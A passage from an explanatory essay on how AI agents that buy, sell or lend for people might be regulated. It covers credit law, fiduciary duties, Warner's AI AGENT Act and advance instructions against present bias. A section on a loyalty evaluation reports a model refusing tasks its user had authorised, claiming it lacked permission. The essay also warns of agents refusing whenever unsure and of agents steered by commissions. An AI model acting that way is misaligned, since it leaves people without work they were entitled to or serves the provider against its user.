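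Lawmakers can also restrict how firms use what they learn about customers. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 limited card companies' ability to raise a borrower's interest rate in response to new information. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (2025) estimates that average prices fell and that borrowers at every credit score gained overall. But prices became too high for over 30 percent of the safest subprime borrowers, those with the best credit scores among people lenders consider risky. A similar rule could stop an AI agent from worsening a customer's terms after learning that the customer is short of money.

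Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* suggests letting people ban themselves from borrowing, as some gamblers ban themselves from casinos. Everyone else could still borrow, but like other voluntary commitments, the ban would do little for naive people, who don't foresee that they'll need it.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It requires member states to prevent excessively expensive credit, for example with caps on interest rates or total cost, but it doesn't set a common limit. The previous directive still covers many agreements made before that date (Bandini 2023, *European Union*).

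Borrowers may also withdraw within 14 days and repay early at any time, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*. If a 30-year claim on a share of someone's future income counted as credit, the right to repay early could let the seller buy it back. The directive covers loans, deferred payments and "similar financial accommodation", so whether it covers such claims is debatable.

Member states had until November 2025 to pass the necessary laws. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France and Slovakia among those that have fully done so. The law firm A&L Goodbody reported that Ireland had not yet published its legislation and that the directive leaves 23 choices to each country. People's protection could therefore differ considerably between countries.

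In the United States, the states set most usury limits. A federal law has capped the annual rate on loans to military personnel at 36 percent since 2007, and a 2023 Senate bill would extend that cap to everyone. FEE's *Trump's Credit Card Rate Cap* (2026) reports that President Trump called in January 2026 for a 10 percent limit on credit card interest, which Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had proposed in a 2025 bill. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

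The 2010 law that created the CFPB forbids it to set a general usury limit. Its 2017 rule required payday lenders to check whether borrowers could repay, but the CFPB later revoked that requirement. The main part of the rule that survived requires lenders to get a borrower's permission before trying again to withdraw money from their bank account after two failed attempts in a row. In March 2025 the CFPB said it would not prioritise enforcing this part. A firm whose AI agent lends across the country may therefore face a 36 percent limit in Illinois and no fixed limit in neighbouring Missouri.

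## Should AI agents owe people fiduciary duties?

Fiduciary duties suit a user's agent much better than an agent that buys or lends for a firm, because no agent can be loyal to both sides of a deal. But even a perfectly loyal agent needs a rule for when its user wants to take a deal for cash today that they would have refused a month earlier. Following a minimum price that the user set in advance looks better than obeying every request or overruling the user.

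### Loyalty and care

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put another person's interests first (loyalty) and handle their affairs competently (care).

Suppose a user's agent is selling the 30-year claim. One fund bids 231. Another bids 220 and offers the company that runs the agent a commission of 15. The agent is disloyal if it picks the lower bid because of the commission. Accepting a bid of 100 because it never looked for others would be careless, even without a commission.

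Lawmakers could impose fiduciary duties on the user's own AI agent, which has agreed to act for the user. Imposing them on an AI counterparty would be a much bigger change.

### Can the other side's agent be loyal to you?

Contract law normally lets each side pursue its own gain. In Laidlaw v. Organ (1817), a New Orleans merchant heard that the War of 1812 had ended and bought tobacco before the news was public. The news raised the price by 30 to 50 percent. The US Supreme Court said he had no duty to share the news with the seller but could not deceive him. In Walford v Miles (1992), Britain's highest court called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

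Full loyalty to the seller would require a fund's agent to pay as much as the fund could afford. A fund that discounts at 3 percent makes nothing if it pays 412 for the 30-year claim, so it would stop buying. The impatient seller would then lose the 67 gained from a sale at 100.

A weaker duty is more practical. Since July 2023, Britain's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Financial Conduct Authority says this does not make firms fiduciaries, so they can still bargain for a profit. Under a similar rule, a fund could pay 100 to someone who understands the offer, but it could not sell a contract with a buyback right to people who, according to its records, will almost certainly never use that right. "Foreseeable harm" is vague, though, so a cautious firm might refuse to deal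 with anyone who seems short of money.

The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger when the firm's agent also gives advice. People who think they are talking to an adviser are less likely to look for other offers. A long dispute in the United States over how brokers sell annuities has centered on this point.

### Do fiduciary duties change how human advisers behave?

A variable annuity is a retirement investment that insurers sell, usually through brokers who earn a commission. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that insurers typically paid brokers more for selling worse annuities. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

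In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 percent, partly because insurers offered more low-expense ones. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors' yearly risk-adjusted returns rose by up to 0.3 percentage points. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, partly because it thought ordinary selling lacked the special trust that makes someone a fiduciary.

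In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared annuity sales on either side of state borders, because some states already treated brokers as fiduciaries and others did not. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year.

A difference of 0.25 percentage points a year adds up. Over 30 years, 100 grows to 432 at 5 percent a year and to 464 at 5.25 percent.

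A loyal adviser can still give bad advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) shows that Canadian advisers traded too often and bought expensive funds for themselves as well as for their clients. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so commissions cannot fully explain their advice. An AI agent designed to serve its users' interests could have the same problem, and it might give the same bad advice to millions of people.

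Duties also achieve little if nobody enforces them. Lawyers are fiduciaries, yet the lawyer who was supposed to give independent advice to lead-poisoning victims was being paid by the company buying their settlements.

These annuity studies show that fiduciary duties can reduce the influence of commissions, which is a different problem from present bias. None of them shows whether a fiduciary would stop a client from taking cash too early.

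### What would the AI AGENT Act require?

The most detailed American proposal for users' AI agents is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. It would let people use an AI agent of their choice on large online platforms and require the agent to act in their interest. The clauses below come from that draft.

| Clause in the June draft | What it could mean for an agent selling a 30-year claim |
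|---|---|
| No action that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user" | It may not choose a lower bid to earn a commission |
| No "reasonably foreseeable harm to the user" | It may not accept a buyback contract if it can foresee that the user will never buy back |
| Nothing inconsistent with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations" | It may not sell if the user only asked it to compare bids |
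| The care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | It should look for several bids on a large claim |
| Real-time records of its actions, available on request | The user can check which bids it received |
| No use of personal data beyond what the service needs | It may not sell funds a list of users whose rent is due |
| No transfer of authority without specific, revocable permission | It may not hand the negotiation to another company's agent |
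| No waiver by contract or any form of consent | Its provider may not offer users a discount for giving up these protections |

A ban on waiving these duties is especially useful against present bias. Without it, a provider could offer users a small sum today to waive the duties, and naive users would accept because they expect to make good decisions later.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. A summary of the introduced version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) includes all of these protections except the limit on transferring authority. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. It has not become law. In *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, Belmore (2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills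 in the autumn, though that may have been another bill in the same package.

Under the draft, companies would have to register their agents with the FTC, which could remove agents that broke the rules. Each affected user would count as a separate violation when setting fines. But a company would be responsible for its agents' breaches only if there were a pattern of them or it had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them. Someone who sells one 30-year claim through a careless agent might therefore get no help.

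The draft also forbids actions that benefit "the custodial user agent", its term for the software, but doesn't mention the company behind it. A court would probably include the company, since software can't receive a commission itself, but lawmakers could easily name the company explicitly.

Commissions can hurt users even when an agent picks the highest bid. Suppose every fund would spend 231 on a claim, including a commission of 20 for the agent's provider. The agent truthfully reports that the best bid is 211, and the user loses 20. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office says the draft might allow affiliate links, which pay a provider for sending customers to a seller, as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the user's. Banning buyers from paying providers would better protect users who are selling, but users would then have to pay for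 their agents another way.

The bill's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover the other party's agent. The duties apply only to agents that users authorise to act for them on large platforms, which the draft defines as those with more than 50 million American customers. A fund's buying agent would therefore owe the seller nothing. It is also unclear whether the duties would apply when a user's agent deals directly with a small fund.

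### Who should owe the duty?

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose making companies fiduciaries when they develop or deploy AI agents that act for users. They argue that disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough, because users often cannot see which options an agent rejected. For instance, if an AI travel agent books a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, the user may never learn that a cheaper hotel had better reviews.

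Their proposal has four parts:

- Companies would disclose commissions and other commercial relationships that could influence an agent.
- Their agents could not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests.
- Companies could use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
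- Agents would need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The duties would apply only while an agent was acting for a user, and only to the task the user gave it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors such as health care and finance, where the law already imposes similar duties. They do not rely on private lawsuits alone, because users may never notice a breach and may lose little from each one. They would also require companies to report incidents in which agents cause financial damage, exceed their authority or seriously depart from instructions.

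The proposal builds on *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), in which the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect sensitive data should owe users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users' data. They also feared that a fiduciary label would distract from stronger measures, such as limiting companies' market power.

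Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance already balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders. How well this works for AI agents probably depends on who pays the company that provides them. A company funded by subscriptions can be loyal to its clients without giving up its main income, but a company that earns most of its money from fund commissions can't.

The legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that existing law does not make AI agents fiduciaries. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her forthcoming article, which calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship. A legal agent can owe compensation for losses, so it needs assets of its own. An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, however independently it works.

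This is compatible with the case for fiduciary duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that software cannot owe them, and that existing agency law probably won't impose them on the software's makers, because users don't directly control what the agent does. Congress would therefore have to create the duty.

But treating an AI agent as a tool also puts risk on its user. If someone tells their agent to "raise a bit of cash" and it sells part of their pension, the buyer may hold them to the sale. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user or who pays when it exceeds its authority.

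Treating the AI as a legal agent could help the naive seller in one respect. The law generally treats people as knowing what their agents know, if it matters to the agent's work. If a fund's AI had estimated that a customer had only a 10 percent chance of using a buyback right, the fund could not claim that it didn't know. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits. Mik is more cautious, because it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows". Requiring funds to keep the forecasts that their AIs use to set prices would achieve much the same thing without changing agency law.

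Responsibility is also hard to assign because several companies may shape one agent. The agency law paper *AI Agents are not ready* notes that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence what an agent does. A model's developer might not know that a company using the model in its app takes commissions from funds. It would be fairer to hold each company responsible for the conflicts of interest it creates or could reasonably discover.

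### Can anyone test whether an agent is loyal?

Companies could accept duties of loyalty by contract without waiting for Congress. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included such duties. The terms mostly told users not to rely on the output for professional advice and limited the company's liability.

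Software companies that serve law firms often do the opposite and agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for their communications with clients. This suggests that AI companies could accept limited duties if enough customers demanded them. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* suggests that fiduciary status could give a provider a competitive advantage. However, naive people may see no reason to pay for fiduciary status.

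Greenwood also built a test of whether an agent keeps to such a contract. In the test, GPT-4o mini, a small, already old model, received a list of duties and a file stating what the user had authorised, then responded to 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and seven involving businesses. Seven simple programs checked particular behaviours, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation. Another language model judged whether each response as a whole was what a fiduciary should do.

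| Test | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement by a language model | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Gave the user a chance to confirm or correct | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Resisted payments from sellers | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The last row matters most for loyalty, but only three scenarios tested it. An agent that gave in to a commission one time in three would still have about a 30 percent chance of passing all three. Greenwood warns that the results describe these scenarios and are not broad evidence that the model is loyal.

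The main failure was excessive caution. The model sometimes refused a task the user had authorised, saying it lacked permission. Regulators should watch for this, because a company that fears fines for harm may prefer an agent that does too little. An agent that keeps refusing would not help someone who needs to sell a claim to pay for an operation.

The tests also don't account for present bias. They check whether an agent follows its user's instructions, but a present-biased user may give instructions today that contradict what they wanted last month.

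### Obey today's instruction or protect long-run preferences?

The present-biased seller from the first section values the claim at 131 by their long-run preferences, but at only 92 when cash is available immediately. A fund offers 100, and the seller tells their agent to accept.

The two sets of preferences conflict only if the best bid is between 92 and 131. Below 92 the person would refuse to sell even today, and above 131 they would sell even if they had decided in advance. So an agent that finds a bid of 231 by shopping around removes the conflict. For someone with a beta of 0.87 instead of 0.7, the range shrinks to 114–131.

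An agent can correct a user's false forecast without choosing between the user's present and long-run preferences. If a naive user wants a contract with a buyback right, and the agent has good evidence that they will probably never use that right, the duty of care requires the agent to tell them.

Existing fiduciary law offers two models for an AI agent that faces a real conflict. Someone acting as another person's agent must generally follow that person's lawful instructions. A trustee, who manages property for a beneficiary, follows the trust document and may have to refuse what the beneficiary wants.

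In Claflin v. Claflin (1889), a father's will left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son asked for everything before he turned 25, but the Massachusetts court made him wait. In England, by contrast, Saunders v Vautier (1841) let a beneficiary claim his inheritance at 21 although the will delayed it until 25. Many American trusts also have a "spendthrift" clause that stops beneficiaries from selling their future payments. These rules concern conflicts between a giver and a recipient, but a person may deserve more freedom to change plans they made for themselves.

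Warner's draft does not specify which model an AI agent should follow. Selling for 100 may cause foreseeable harm, but refusing ignores the user's directions. Because the duties restrict how an agent manages a user's affairs, an agent that does nothing might not breach either clause. That would give providers a reason to refuse whenever they were unsure, and users could not solve the problem by consenting because the draft bans waivers.

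The table shows how four possible rules would affect the present-biased seller and an impatient seller who discounts at 12 percent. Gains and losses are relative to keeping the claim, judged by each person's long-run preferences.

| Rule for an offer of 100 | Present-biased seller | Impatient seller |
|---|---|---|
| Obey today's instruction | Sells and loses 31 | Sells and gains 67 |
| Ask for confirmation, then obey | Sells and loses 31 | Sells and gains 67 |
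| Refuse any price below 131 | Keeps the claim | Keeps the claim, missing a gain of 67 |
| Follow a minimum price set in advance | Keeps the claim | Sells and gains 67 |

Confirmation makes no difference in this model, and neither does a cooling-off rule that delays only the decision. The approval that Genasci Smith and colleagues would require for high-stakes actions is therefore more useful against an agent's errors than against present bias.

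Refusing every price below 131 helps on average only if more than 68 percent of users are present-biased and the rest are impatient. An agent could try to tell the two groups apart, but both ask for the same thing today, and their past choices are only a rough guide. An agent that mistook impatient users for present-biased ones would overrule people who disagreed with it about how much the future matters.

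### Instructions given in advance

A minimum price avoids this guesswork, because the agent doesn't need to know why users' answers differ. When no offer is waiting, the agent asks each user for the lowest price they would accept next month for a payment of 1,000 due in 30 years. The present-biased user says 131, because both the cash and the later payment are in the future. The impatient user says 33.

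The instruction must be hard to change on the spot, or the present-biased user will lower the minimum price to 100 as soon as the offer arrives. If a change takes a week, selling next week for 100 feels like getting 70 today, while the claim still feels worth 92, so they leave the minimum alone. This works like the delay before payment in a cooling-off rule, but people can choose it for themselves and set different prices.

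One instruction could also cover hundreds of small sales. If the minimum price were 131 for every 1,000, the agent would refuse to sell a claim to 40 for 4, because the minimum for that claim would be 5.24.

People sometimes want to bind themselves. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent of those offered it accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had risen by about 80 percent relative to a control group.

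But people can also choose the wrong commitments. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes another Philippine experiment, in which people chose a savings plan and a penalty for abandoning it. Of those who signed up, 55 percent defaulted and paid the penalty. An agent's advance instructions should therefore impose a delay rather than a fine when people change their minds.

As with other voluntary commitments, many naive people would never set a minimum. The week's delay could instead be the default for large claims, and users could turn it off with a week's notice. Naive users would have little reason to turn it off, since they don't expect the delay to hurt them. Impatient users could still sell by setting a low price in advance.

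Advance instructions can also become outdated. Someone who set a minimum of 131 may since have fallen ill or lost their job, and may now have good reasons to accept less. As in the dispute over which preferences measure welfare, the person's earlier judgment is not always right. The agent could release a small advance for urgent bills, or let the user name someone beforehand who can approve an exception. That person would need to be independent of the buyer.

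Another difficulty is that users can get around their own agent. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, promises that people will be able to change agents freely, which makes it harder for a bad provider to trap its customers. But this freedom also lets someone who wants 100 tonight replace a careful agent with one that will accept the fund's offer. They could also accept the offer themselves.

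The digital credentials proposed by Genasci Smith and colleagues might help. They would let a company check, before it deals with an agent, whom the agent represents and what it may do. The credential could show that the user has asked for a week's delay on sales of long-term claims. If the law required buyers to check for such a request even when the user approached them directly, users could no longer avoid the delay by switching agents. The credential should not reveal the user's minimum price, though, because a fund willing to pay 231 would then have a good reason to offer 131.
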